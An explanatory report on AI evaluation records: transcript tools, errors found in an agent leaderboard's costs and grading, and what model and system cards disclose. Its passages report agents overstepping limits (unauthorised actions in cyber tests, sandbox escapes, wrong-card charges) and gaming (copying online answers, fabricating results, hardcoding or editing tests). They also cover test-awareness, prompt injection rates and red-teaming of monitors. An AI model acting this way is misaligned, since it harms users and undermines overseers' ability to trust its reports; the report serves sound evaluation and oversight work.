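Records of long attempts used to take up a lot of space because the model receives the whole conversation again before each new message, and Inspect recorded that input every time. For an attempt with 400 model messages and 400 tool outputs, it stored about 160,000 copies of messages. Inspect can now store each repeated message once. Together with better compression, this makes files from typical agent tests about ten times smaller.

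Inspect also displays a running count of refusals during a test, and testers can set it to log each refusal as a warning or to fail the attempt immediately. These features could have alerted testers to a model like B4 on the first day. A counter might still miss refusals that a model types into a tool, since they look like ordinary tool calls.

By default, Inspect keeps the exact data exchanged with the developer's servers only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail. To record every call in full, testers have to turn that setting on beforehand. But Inspect saves the IDs of requests to most major developers, so testers can ask a developer about a particular request.

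Testers sometimes need to correct a score, such as after finding a bug in the grading program. Inspect's editing function keeps the old score and records who made the change and why. This protects well against confusion, but the log is not tamper-evident. The person making the edit supplies the name, and anyone with permission to change the file can overwrite it without using the editing function.

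### How Inspect Scout searches transcripts

Inspect Scout is a free search tool that UK AISI developed with Meridian Labs, a software organisation whose staff also worked on the seven-step paper. A user writes a scanner, points the program at a folder of logs and gets back a table of results (Meridian Labs, *Inspect Scout*).

The simplest scanner searches messages of a chosen type for a list of words. For a language-model scanner, the user writes a question, such as whether a faulty environment stopped the agent from finishing, and chooses whether the answer should be yes or no, a number, or one of several categories. Scout numbers the messages before passing them to the model, so the explanation in the results table can refer to particular ones. The user can click from the table to the transcript.

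For validation, the user supplies a two-column file of transcript IDs and correct answers. Scout compares its results with these answers each time the scanner runs. This makes it easy to check the effect of rewording a question, though someone still has to read the transcripts and supply the answers.

UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* lists some ready-made scanners. One looks for refusals, another for signs that a model has detected it is being tested, and a third for commands that failed because the testers had not installed a program. The third needs no language model because these failures produce a standard error message.

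Scout can also read records from other software, including MLflow and Weights & Biases' tracing product, so a company could use the same scanner on a test and on an agent that serves customers. Docent, a transcript tool from the research organisation Transluce, can import Inspect's files.

### Reliance on transcripts in late 2026

The 2025 study examined tests that had already finished. Reviewing a test afterwards can correct its score but can't stop an agent from doing damage while the test runs. In July 2026, agents in the institute's cybersecurity tests took unauthorised actions against real people who had nothing to do with the tests. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that these actions caused no real-world harm. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*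 (2026) reports that the institute has since tightened the agents' internet access and begun monitoring tests as they run.

Transcripts remain strong evidence of open refusals and broken tools, which leave plain traces such as B4's thousands of apologies. They are weaker evidence that a model behaved well, because a scanner that finds no problems may have missed some. Using transcripts to show good behaviour is also becoming harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people catch a model's undesirable behaviour are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

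## The Holistic Agent Leaderboard and the errors in its records

The UK AI Security Institute kept its test transcripts private, so outsiders could not check its scores. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public ranking of AI agents from a team led by Princeton University, publishes the logs behind its scores. It launched in October 2025 to help people choose an agent. Eleven months later, a researcher outside the project used the logs to show that many of the listed costs were double the true costs and that one scaffold's listed accuracy was much too low.

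HAL lists the cost of each agent next to its accuracy. The team's page *About HAL* gives the example of an agent that is 1% more accurate than another but costs ten times as much, which few buyers would want. On a test of web navigation, Claude Sonnet 4 with one scaffold scored 40% at a listed cost of $1,577, while GPT-5 with a different scaffold scored 42% for $171. For each benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks), a chart marks the agents with the best accuracy for a given budget.

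*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The attempts cost about $40,000, and the published logs contain 2.5 billion tokens of exchanges with the models. Most combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark ran only once because repeating them was too expensive, so small differences in accuracy may be due to chance.

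The project's website, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, now shows a total of 26,597 attempts. The team has stopped adding new models while it studies how reliable agents are, so buyers can no longer use the leaderboard to compare the newest models.

### How the leaderboard captures a model call

To test an agent, a developer supplies one function that takes a task and returns an answer. HAL's software runs the rest of the evaluation. It can run hundreds of attempts at once on separate virtual machines, which cuts the evaluation time from weeks to hours.

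The software records each attempt with Weave, the tracing product from Weights & Biases. It starts Weave at the beginning of each run (one agent's pass through all of a benchmark's tasks) and gives the run an identifier. Weave then automatically records every call to a model or tool, including the settings and the number of tokens. Each call also carries a task identifier, so the software can sort thousands of calls by task. The software calculates the cost by multiplying the number of tokens by the model developer's prices. In September 2025, a million input tokens cost $15 with Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.10 with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

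Model developers use different request formats, so HAL's agents usually send their requests through LiteLLM, a library that translates one format into the others. A single request can therefore pass through two pieces of software, and Weave can record it at each one.

The team encrypts the logs so that programs collecting web pages for training data don't pick up the test answers. Anyone can decrypt the logs with a script from the website.

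### Applying written criteria with Docent

Reading all the transcripts by hand would have taken too long, so HAL's team used Docent, Transluce's transcript tool, on 2,184 transcripts from four benchmarks. A Docent user writes a rubric, a set of criteria for one kind of behaviour, and a language model decides whether each transcript meets them. HAL's team used GPT-5 as the language model.

The rubrics covered six subjects: breaking instructions, misusing tools, recovering from errors, checking results, obstacles in the test environment, and cheating. For each benchmark, the team started with a simple question and refined it, usually into a decision tree. On AssistantBench, a test of web research, the final rubric for misusing tools applied if an agent failed at the same navigation step at least twice in a row without changing its approach. One agent did this by clicking a pop-up exactly the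 same way three times.

The team then checked some of the flagged transcripts by hand to measure precision, the share of flags that were correct.

| Benchmark | Rubric | Flagged transcripts checked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | Breaking instructions | 49 | 0.87 |
| CORE-Bench, on reproducing research | Checking results | 31 | 1.00 |
| TAU-bench, on airline customer service | Breaking instructions | 36 | 0.94 |

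These are good results, but the check covered only three rubrics, none of them about cheating. It also did not measure recall. Kapoor and colleagues explain that false alarms are much easier to check than missed cases when transcripts are so long. Their counts of bad behaviour could therefore be too low.

On one AssistantBench rubric, the team also compared GPT-5's verdicts with Claude Sonnet 4's. The two models' agreement was 0.82 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That is fairly high, though the models could both be wrong where they agree.

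### Answers found online and charges to the wrong card

In eight AssistantBench attempts, an agent found the benchmark's answer online, either on a site for research papers or in a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. One task was to find the closest place to eat near a Connecticut state park that was still open at 11 p.m. on Wednesdays. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the question in the dataset along with its answer, McDonald's. It wrote that the dataset seemed to be for testing AI systems, then planned a search to confirm the answer.

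The agents may not have set out to cheat. In a talk, HAL researcher Kirgis (2025) described Claude 3.7 Sonnet finding an answer after the dataset came up in a web search. GPT-4.1 found an answer in a paper's summary and decided not to use it. But a copied answer scores the same as one the agent works out, and only the transcript shows the difference.

Agents also took shortcuts on tests whose answers were not online. On CORE-Bench, which asks an agent to run a paper's code and report the results, DeepSeek V3 ran into errors and edited a file to put in made-up numbers.

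The airline test had the most worrying examples. Claude Opus 4.1 paid for a booking with the wrong credit card and could not reverse the charge. In another attempt, it charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer whose budget was $1,000. The customers were simulated, so nobody lost money. The test gives such attempts a score of zero, the same as for an agent that does nothing when it should have made a booking. A real airline would much prefer the agent that did nothing.

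All of the published booking errors came from one scaffold, TAU-bench Few Shot, which was part of the benchmark's official code. The scaffold also has a serious fault, because some of the worked examples it puts into the model's instructions came from the test itself. Docent helped the team discover this after they had spent $1,000 on the tests. The team left the scaffold out of its benchmark analysis, and the scaffold's results were removed on 8 December 2025, according to the leaderboard page *TAU-bench Airline*.

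The leak makes the scaffold's accuracy figures meaningless. The booking errors are still real, since the agents made them even with some of the test's examples in their instructions, but they don't show how often an agent with a different scaffold would charge the wrong card.

A later version of the paper, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), adds a statistical comparison of attempts on the other three benchmarks, adjusting for differences in model, task and length. Agents that checked their results had 1.87 times the odds of success of agents that didn't, for example about a 65% chance compared with 50%. This correlation could arise partly because an agent that is already doing well has more to check.

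### Nested spans that doubled the cost

In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Yangze Liu (2026) of Shandong University (not the Liu who developed OLMoTrace) recalculated parts of the leaderboard from its public files, without running any agents or calling any models. The work took a few days and uncovered three errors in HAL's records.

The first error is that HAL counted the cost of some requests twice. When a request passes through a wrapper library such as LiteLLM, Weave can record an outer span for the wrapper and an inner span for the developer's own library, which sends the request. Both spans contain the same response and token count, and HAL's software added up every span. The following request is invented but uses the real prices of Claude Opus 4.1, $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens.

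| What the software adds up | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer span (wrapper) | 10,000 | 400 | $0.18 |
| Inner span (developer's library) | 10,000 | 400 | $0.18 |
| Both spans, as HAL did | 20,000 | 800 | $0.36 |
| Outer span only, the correct method | 10,000 | 400 | $0.18 |

The airline leaderboard lists Claude Opus 4.1, with high reasoning and the Tool-Calling scaffold, at $149.98 for 50 tasks, or about $3.00 per task. The costs in the outermost spans add up to $74.99, or about $1.50 per task. Both prices are plausible, so a reader could not have spotted the error from the page.

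Of the 134 runs with logs that Liu examined, 70 recorded exactly double the true usage and 46 recorded the right amount. Most of the remaining 18 probably mixed nested calls with single ones. The doubling depended on the scaffold and the model's developer, which makes cost comparisons unreliable, whereas doubling every cost would have kept the ranking by cost correct. For example, if two equally accurate agents truly cost $40 and $60, but HAL doubles only the first cost to $80, a buyer would pick the more expensive agent.

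Buyers can't fix this by halving the prices, either, because they can't tell which ones are doubled. The airline page lists two runs of Claude Opus 4.1, one at $149.98 with 52% accuracy and one at $69.78 with 50%. If only the $149.98 is doubled, the runs cost nearly the same, but if both figures are doubled, one run cost about twice as much as the other.

Across all the runs with usable data, the reported cost was 36.5% too high. The $40,000 total in the original paper may also be too high, if the team calculated it from the same figures. The team knew about the duplicates and removed redundant Weave calls before giving transcripts to Docent, but the code that calculated costs still counted them.

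### Attempts that the grader never scored

In the airline benchmark, the agent talks to a customer played by a language model and changes bookings in a database. A grading program then compares the database with the one that a correct solution would produce. The program runs only if the agent transfers the customer to a human or the simulated customer replies with a stop marker, either of which formally ends the conversation.

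HAL tested its own general-purpose scaffold, the Generalist, against Tool-Calling, a scaffold made for this benchmark. The Generalist works until it considers the task done, sends the customer one closing message and exits. The simulated customer usually doesn't reply with the stop marker, and without it the grader never runs and HAL's software stores a score of zero. For example, an agent might correctly move a flight to Tuesday, tell the customer and exit, and the record would show a failure.

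The grader scored 98% of the Tool-Calling agent's attempts but only 51% of the Generalist agent's. The unscored attempts had a median of nine actions, far below the limit, so the agents had not run out of steps.

Liu replayed the agent's own actions from the logs in a fresh copy of the database and applied the benchmark's scoring rule. The comparison covered the 41 tasks (out of 50) whose correct solution reads or changes the database. The Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43. Tool-Calling had led by 13 points across the nine models that HAL had run with both scaffolds, but after rescoring the two scaffolds tied. The table shows five of these models.

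| Model | Tool-Calling | Generalist as published | Generalist with every attempt graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| o4-mini | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| o3 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

The order of the scaffolds changed for only one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The Generalist still trails for seven of the nine models, mostly by a few points. Each model has between 40 and 82 Generalist attempts, so gaps that small could be due to chance.

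The correction makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show that the Generalist is good at the job. Most of the gain came from tasks where the correct solution only looks something up. The benchmark passes these if the database is unchanged at the end, so an agent that does nothing also passes. On tasks that require a change to the database, the Generalist's score rose less, from 0.28 to 0.33. This smaller gain is stronger evidence because it came from 23 attempts in which the agent had made the required change but received a zero.

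The corrected scores still depend on a flawed benchmark. On HAL's reliability page, *Benchmark*, the team notes that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known faults in their grading or instructions, such as wrong answer keys.

In their original paper, Kapoor and colleagues concluded that general-purpose scaffolds are a lot less accurate than specialised ones. Their figures came from two benchmarks other than the airline test, one on reproducing research and one on fixing software, where the specialised scaffold did better in 20 of 24 comparisons. The grading error in the airline test doesn't affect those results.

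### The grader's actions in the agent's record

The third error is that HAL recorded the grader's actions as the agent's, which would mislead anyone who studies what the agents did. TAU-bench adds every action in its simulated airline to one list, and HAL saved that list as the agent's actions. The list also includes the grader's actions because, to find out what the database should look like, the grader resets the data and carries out the correct solution using the same function as the agent.

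Suppose a customer asks to cancel a booking, and an agent with the Generalist scaffold looks up the booking, gives up and transfers the customer to a human. The saved record would look like this, without the last column.

| Saved action | Who really took it |
|---|---|
| Look up booking | Agent |
| Transfer to a human | Agent |
| Look up booking | Grader |
| Cancel booking | Grader |
| Send closing message | Scaffold |

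A reader would think that the agent had cancelled the booking after all. A program that checked only the end of each record for the grader's actions would miss these, because the scaffold's closing message comes after them.

Liu compared the saved actions with the tool calls in the model's own output and found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. The contamination was worst in 58 records that contained the entire correct solution even though the agent had made no tool calls.

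Replaying a record's actions is also a way to test its accuracy, since an accurate record should produce the recorded score again. For tasks with at least two steps, replaying reproduced the score for 70% of the saved records, and for 92% after Liu removed the grader's actions.

Researchers increasingly use collections of agent records as datasets. A developer who trained a new agent on these records would partly train it on the answer key. An auditor who counted cancellations would include some that no agent had made. The raw logs of the model's output were correct, so someone who knew about the errors could repair the records.

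### Old files and new graders

Changes to the grading program can also introduce errors into a leaderboard. Benchmark developers fix bugs and publish new versions. To keep old results comparable, they offer re-grading, which applies the new grader to saved transcripts. Liu tested re-grading on τ²-bench, which succeeded the airline benchmark and also covers banking and telephone support.

The banking update went well. The developers announced that old and new scores were not comparable and published the leaderboard as it stood before and after the change. Re-grading did not turn any successes into failures, but it moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth, so even a correct fix can change which agent a buyer would choose.

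An update to the airline tasks changed the scoring criteria for 14 of the 50 tasks. The list of changes included the task fixes but no warning that scores were no longer comparable. When Liu re-graded four older files, 77 of 800 attempts changed between success and failure, some in each direction, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places. A comparison between a re-graded file and an older one would partly reflect the change in criteria.

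The telecoms files had the largest error. Some tests use a solo mode, in which there is no simulated customer and the agent also operates the customer's tools, such as the settings on a phone. The re-grading program detects this mode by looking for one agent name. Four files came from a closely related agent with a slightly different name, so the program rebuilt the test without the customer's tools, and every replayed action that needed one of them failed. The program printed a warning for each failed call but still calculated a score. The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, one of them from 0.99 to 0.17. A similar file with the expected name kept its original score, which is good evidence that the name check was the cause.

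### The maintainers' response and four proposed checks

Liu reported the three HAL errors on 3 September 2026. On 7 October, a member of the HAL team replied that the team had reproduced all three on its own copy of the files. By then the team had added notes to the leaderboard, dated 5 October. The notes say that some costs are too high by varying amounts, and that the Generalist's airline scores are a lower bound that readers should not compare directly with Tool-Calling's. Another note tells users to remove the reference solution from the records before studying an agent's actions.

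The team responded quickly and openly, but the numbers had not changed by 3 November. The team had not yet recalculated the costs, and the downloadable records still contained the grader's actions. People who had downloaded the files earlier or copied a figure into a paper would not see the notes. The developers of the two airline benchmarks had not replied to Liu's reports, and an outside programmer's fix for the solo-mode error was still waiting for approval.

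Liu proposes four checks, each of which needs only a few lines of code:

1. Publish the share of attempts that the grader scored. The Generalist's entry would have read "accuracy 0.30, graded 51%".
2. Add up costs from the outermost spans only, and publish the ratio between the total for all spans and that figure. A ratio of exactly 2 almost certainly means double counting.
3. Label every recorded action with its source: the agent, the simulated customer or the grader.
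4. Name the version of the grader behind each score. After re-grading, publish what changed for each task, and stop with an error if too many replayed actions give different results from the originals.

The first check is probably the most valuable for buyers, because it needs no technical knowledge. With it, they would have seen that half the evidence was missing, though they still would not have known the Generalist's true accuracy. The third check matters more to researchers, who otherwise have to work out the source of each action from its position in the list.

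Liu also suggests putting a file of known errors inside each download, so that the warning travels with the data.

These checks catch the errors that Liu found, but other kinds may exist. Liu expects similar errors on other leaderboards because many use nested logging, graders that wait for a conversation to end, and results from earlier versions. This is reasonable, but the evidence so far comes from only two leaderboards.

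### What public logs made possible

Nobody outside HAL could have found its errors from the scores alone. A zero for an unscored attempt looks like any other failure, and a doubled price can't be distinguished from a correct one. Liu needed the individual spans to recalculate the costs, and the model's own output to separate the agent's actions from the grader's. If HAL had published only its rankings, as many leaderboards do, the errors would probably still be unknown.

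But the errors went unreported for months while the logs were public. Rerunning HAL's software would not have revealed them, because it would have made the same mistakes. Docent was also unlikely to find them, since the team had asked it about the agents' behaviour and the faults were in the programs that scored and recorded that behaviour. Someone had to recalculate the results independently and compare them with the published ones, and nobody was assigned to do so.

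The consequences for buyers are hard to judge. Liu thinks the leaderboard still works as a rough guide, because none of the errors changes which generation of models is stronger. But a company that used it to choose between two scaffolds, or to get the most accuracy for its budget, could easily have chosen wrongly. Liu's paper reports no such case.

The audit also needed correcting. In the September report, Liu counted an attempt as graded only if the grader's actions came at the end of the record. This missed 73 Generalist attempts in which those actions came in the middle, so the report understated how often the grader had run. Liu posted a correction in the same public discussion on 2 November and has published the scripts so that others can check the new figures.

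## What model cards and system cards tell customers

Yangze Liu could correct HAL's figures because the logs behind them were public. A bank or hospital choosing a model seldom gets any logs. Instead, it gets a model card or a system card written by the developer. A model card describes the model's purpose, training, test results and limits in a few pages. A system card is a much longer report on a major model's tests, risks and safeguards. The developer decides which of its records to tell the customer about in either document.

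### Three forms from 2018 and 2019

Timnit Gebru, Jamie Morgenstern and colleagues proposed a standard form for documenting datasets in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). Even a cheap electronic component comes with a datasheet that gives its operating limits, and they wanted the same for training data. In a datasheet, a dataset's creators explain why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, which uses suit it, how they distribute it and who maintains it. Gebru and colleagues mainly wanted to prevent people from training a model on one population and using it on another.

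One question on the form is whether anyone removed items or processed missing values. If the invented lender's staff had answered it in May, the head of credit risk could have learned about the missing self-employed borrowers before approving version 8.

Matthew Arnold, Rachel Bellamy and colleagues at IBM proposed *FactSheets* in the same year. A FactSheet covers a finished AI service, which may combine several models that the customer never sees. The format is based on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer vouches that a product meets a standard. The supplier states what the service is for, how well it performs, whether anyone tested it for bias and resistance to attacks, and how it handles data unlike its training data. The researchers hoped this would stop customers from relying on a service for tasks its supplier had never tested it on.

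Margaret Mitchell, Simone Wu and colleagues followed with *Model Cards for Model Reporting* in January 2019. Their card has nine sections, including one where the developer lists intended and out-of-scope uses. They wanted developers to report results separately for different groups of people, since a single accuracy figure can hide differences between them. A year earlier, Joy Buolamwini and Gebru had found that commercial programs for classifying gender in photographs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

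The lender's tracker had the same weakness, since it recorded only totals. These invented figures add the breakdown that a model card should contain.

| Borrowers | Test loans | Rejected by version 7 | Rejected by version 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 600 | 90 (15.0%) | 240 (40.0%) |
| Everyone else | 9,400 | 1,320 (14.0%) | 1,210 (12.9%) |
| All | 10,000 | 1,410 (14.1%) | 1,450 (14.5%) |

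The overall rejection rate rises by less than half a percentage point, while the rate for self-employed borrowers more than doubles. A table that listed self-employed borrowers separately would make this obvious, but someone has to think to include them. A card with results only by age and sex would not have shown the problem.

### How much developers fill in

Most developers who publish a card leave out the parts a cautious customer needs most. *What's documented in AI?* (Weixin Liang, Nazneen Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analyses 32,111 model cards that were on Hugging Face in 2022, so its figures describe the period before chatbots became common.

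| Section of the card | Share of cards that had it |
|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% |
| Limitations | 17.4% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% |

Training is easy to describe because the developer has just done it, and an experiment tracker can supply the settings. Finding a model's limits takes extra work, and the results may discourage people from using the model. The figures also show only whether a section was present, so a limitations section that consists of "may be biased" counts the same as a page of measured error rates.

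In an experiment, the researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and found a moderate association between adding a card and a rise in weekly downloads. This gives developers a selfish reason to write cards. But downloads are a poor measure of whether a card works, because a good card should persuade some people not to use the model.

Even large companies with lawyers and technical writers leave a lot out. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, each a piece of information that a company either discloses or doesn't. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, OpenAI 35, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Part of the fall came from new indicators and from companies the index had not covered before, so it doesn't mean every developer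 became more secretive. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and how people used their models after release.

The index measures only disclosure. IBM's score of 95 means that IBM answers questions, which helps customers compare products, but a company could also score well by fully describing a dangerous model.

### The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2

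Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. It is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. A customer therefore has to check which of the two a test result applies to. A hospital laboratory, for example, may find that Fable refuses work that Mythos would do.

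The table follows the steps of development. Its last column gives the question that each step raises for a customer.

| Step | What a customer learns | What Anthropic withholds | What could change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Broad kinds of source | The datasets | Was the customer's own test material in the training data? |
| Training | An outline | Details of methods and computing power | Did training reward habits that would cause trouble at work? |
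| Testing | Results on misuse, autonomy, alignment and attacks on agents | Most transcripts and test questions | How often does the model fail at tasks like the customer's? |
| Release | Anthropic's risk ratings; the safeguards on each version | Some of the evidence behind the ratings | Will the safeguards block legitimate work? |
| Use | Results from tests that imitate real use | Most records of other customers' use | Does the model behave as well outside tests? |
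| Update | How the risk has changed since an earlier report | Redacted parts of that report | Is the earlier argument still valid for the new model? |

The section on training is the least detailed. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews each major system card, calls it "the usual model training summary" in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The summary in Anthropic's 2025 cards listed public web pages, data from other companies, work by paid contractors, conversations from users who had agreed to share them, and text generated by models. That is far too general to support a tool like OLMoTrace. *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, notes that Anthropic also left out the number of parameters, the architecture and the training methods for the earlier Mythos 5.

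Anthropic defends the gaps in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), arguing that some details would help malicious actors and that others, such as compute and training information, are commercially sensitive. Both reasons are plausible, but a customer can't tell which one applies to a particular omission, and the second protects the company rather than the public.

The card gives much more detail on testing. It covers biological threats, cyberattacks, influence campaigns and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read, such as an email. It also includes a report by METR on the model's capabilities, so at least some of the evidence comes from outside the company.

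Prompt injection results matter a great deal to a customer whose agent will read web pages or messages from strangers. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, now an older model, in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. A customer who reads only the first figure would badly underestimate the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be 1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. The reported figure was lower, probably because some test cases resisted almost every attack while others were easy.

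Capability results also need careful reading. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often an agent's work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. A year earlier, the best agent scored 2.5%. A customer still has to plan for the work to fall short on most projects, and the average doesn't show which ones.

Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low. One of its tests put the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep an agent away from everything else. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). This large improvement could well persuade a company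 to replace the older model.

The same card also gives a reason to be careful with the number. Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute found in a separate test that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version considered the possibility that it was being tested.

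Suppose the model is tested in 1,000 scenarios. It suspects a test in 960 of them and leaves the sandbox in 19 of those, or 2%. In the other 40, it leaves the sandbox 12 times, or 30%. The overall rate is 3.1%. These numbers are invented, and nothing Anthropic has published suggests so wide a gap, but a customer would need the transcripts, or at least the two separate rates, to rule one out.

### Cheating in training transcripts

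Transcripts come from reinforcement learning as well as testing. In this part of training, a model attempts a task, a program grades the attempt, and behaviour that gets good grades is made more likely. The model can learn to get good grades without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

For example, a developer asks for a function that adds 8% tax to a price, and checks it with prices of 100 and 250. The model writes a function that passes both checks by returning 108 for 100 and 270 for 250, but doesn't work for any other price. In an ordinary test, this would only inflate the model's score, but in training, the model is rewarded for passing and learns to do it again.

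Anthropic disclosed in its February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that the model sometimes returned exactly the values a test expected, or changed the test to match its code, usually after failing several times to find a general solution. Anthropic traced this behavior to reward hacking and reduced it before release, but did not eliminate it. Customers who know this can keep some tests where the model can't access them and reject unrequested changes to test files.

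An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes the company's automated monitoring of transcripts from training and testing, reports evaluations of how well it works, and lists its limitations. Much of the monitoring happens after the fact. Cheating missed in training may already have changed the model's weights, which is more serious than the uncorrected score left by a missed refusal in UK AISI's tests. Anthropic keeps the transcripts internal, so customers have to trust its account of how much cheating it found.

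Anthropic has also disclosed that it broke one of its own training rules in several models before anyone noticed. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the August report, lists other errors the company admitted, including giving unmonitored and unrestricted agents access to sensitive resources. Such admissions are a reason to doubt the company's controls, but a weaker reason to prefer a competitor, because a developer that publishes less may have made the same mistakes.

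### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The Mythos 5.2 card describes alignment risk in terms of what has changed since the August report, so a customer who wants the whole argument has to read both. The public version of the Risk Report has redactions. In October 2026, METR published a review by three of its staff who had read the internal version.

Anthropic makes eight claims to argue that the risk from misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) is low. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they could use without anyone noticing. Others are that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little harm, that severe hidden misalignment across all situations is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably catch much of what remains. Several of the eight claims can each be enough to support the conclusion, so two readers can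 accept it for different reasons.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

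This difference matters to customers because good safeguards might carry over to the next model, while limited capabilities protect only temporarily. Anthropic released a more capable model less than three weeks after the review.

The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had removed from the public one. These changed METR's view of one part of the argument, leading its reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who had read only the public report would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much, though redactions don't always have this effect.

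METR also lists two exercises in 2026 in which testers spent three weeks trying to get past a company's internal monitoring of its agents, at Anthropic in March and at OpenAI in October. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities by attacking the systems rather than by reading about them, so the weakness is not limited to Anthropic.

The October review was also limited. Jurkovic and colleagues call it "relatively lightweight", and they worked only from the Risk Report, without the records behind it. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any passage. It made no redactions, and during its publication review the reviewers made minor changes in response to its comments but kept their conclusions. The veto right still weakens the review, because readers never learn about the reviews that a company blocks.

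### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues that outsiders need to see more than a finished model. It gives three reasons. Some severe risks arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. Many such risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, for example on whether its monitors cover every agent. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to sell or supply such assessments, but the records of Mythos 5.2 support the third reason well.

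On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six team members have company equipment, a workspace and internal tools. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. This comparison makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, because Anthropic invited METR voluntarily, whereas a bank can't decide to end its examination.

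Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, which have less access and narrower rights to publish. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the companies they evaluate.

METR's staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that they could freely share their main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors develop AI faster.

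METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see roughly how much is missing, but they can't weigh the evidence themselves. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have drawn a different conclusion from the same records.

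On the same day, METR published a separate review of what Anthropic had written about this subject in August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such a threshold is supposed to prompt action before the danger is serious, so a disagreement about whether a model has crossed it matters even when both sides agree that the current risk is low.

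OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November, with four organisations.

| Assessor | Subject | Length or scale |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert safeguards, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; later, its monitoring | Two planned assessments |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks on site |
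| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Continuing work, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

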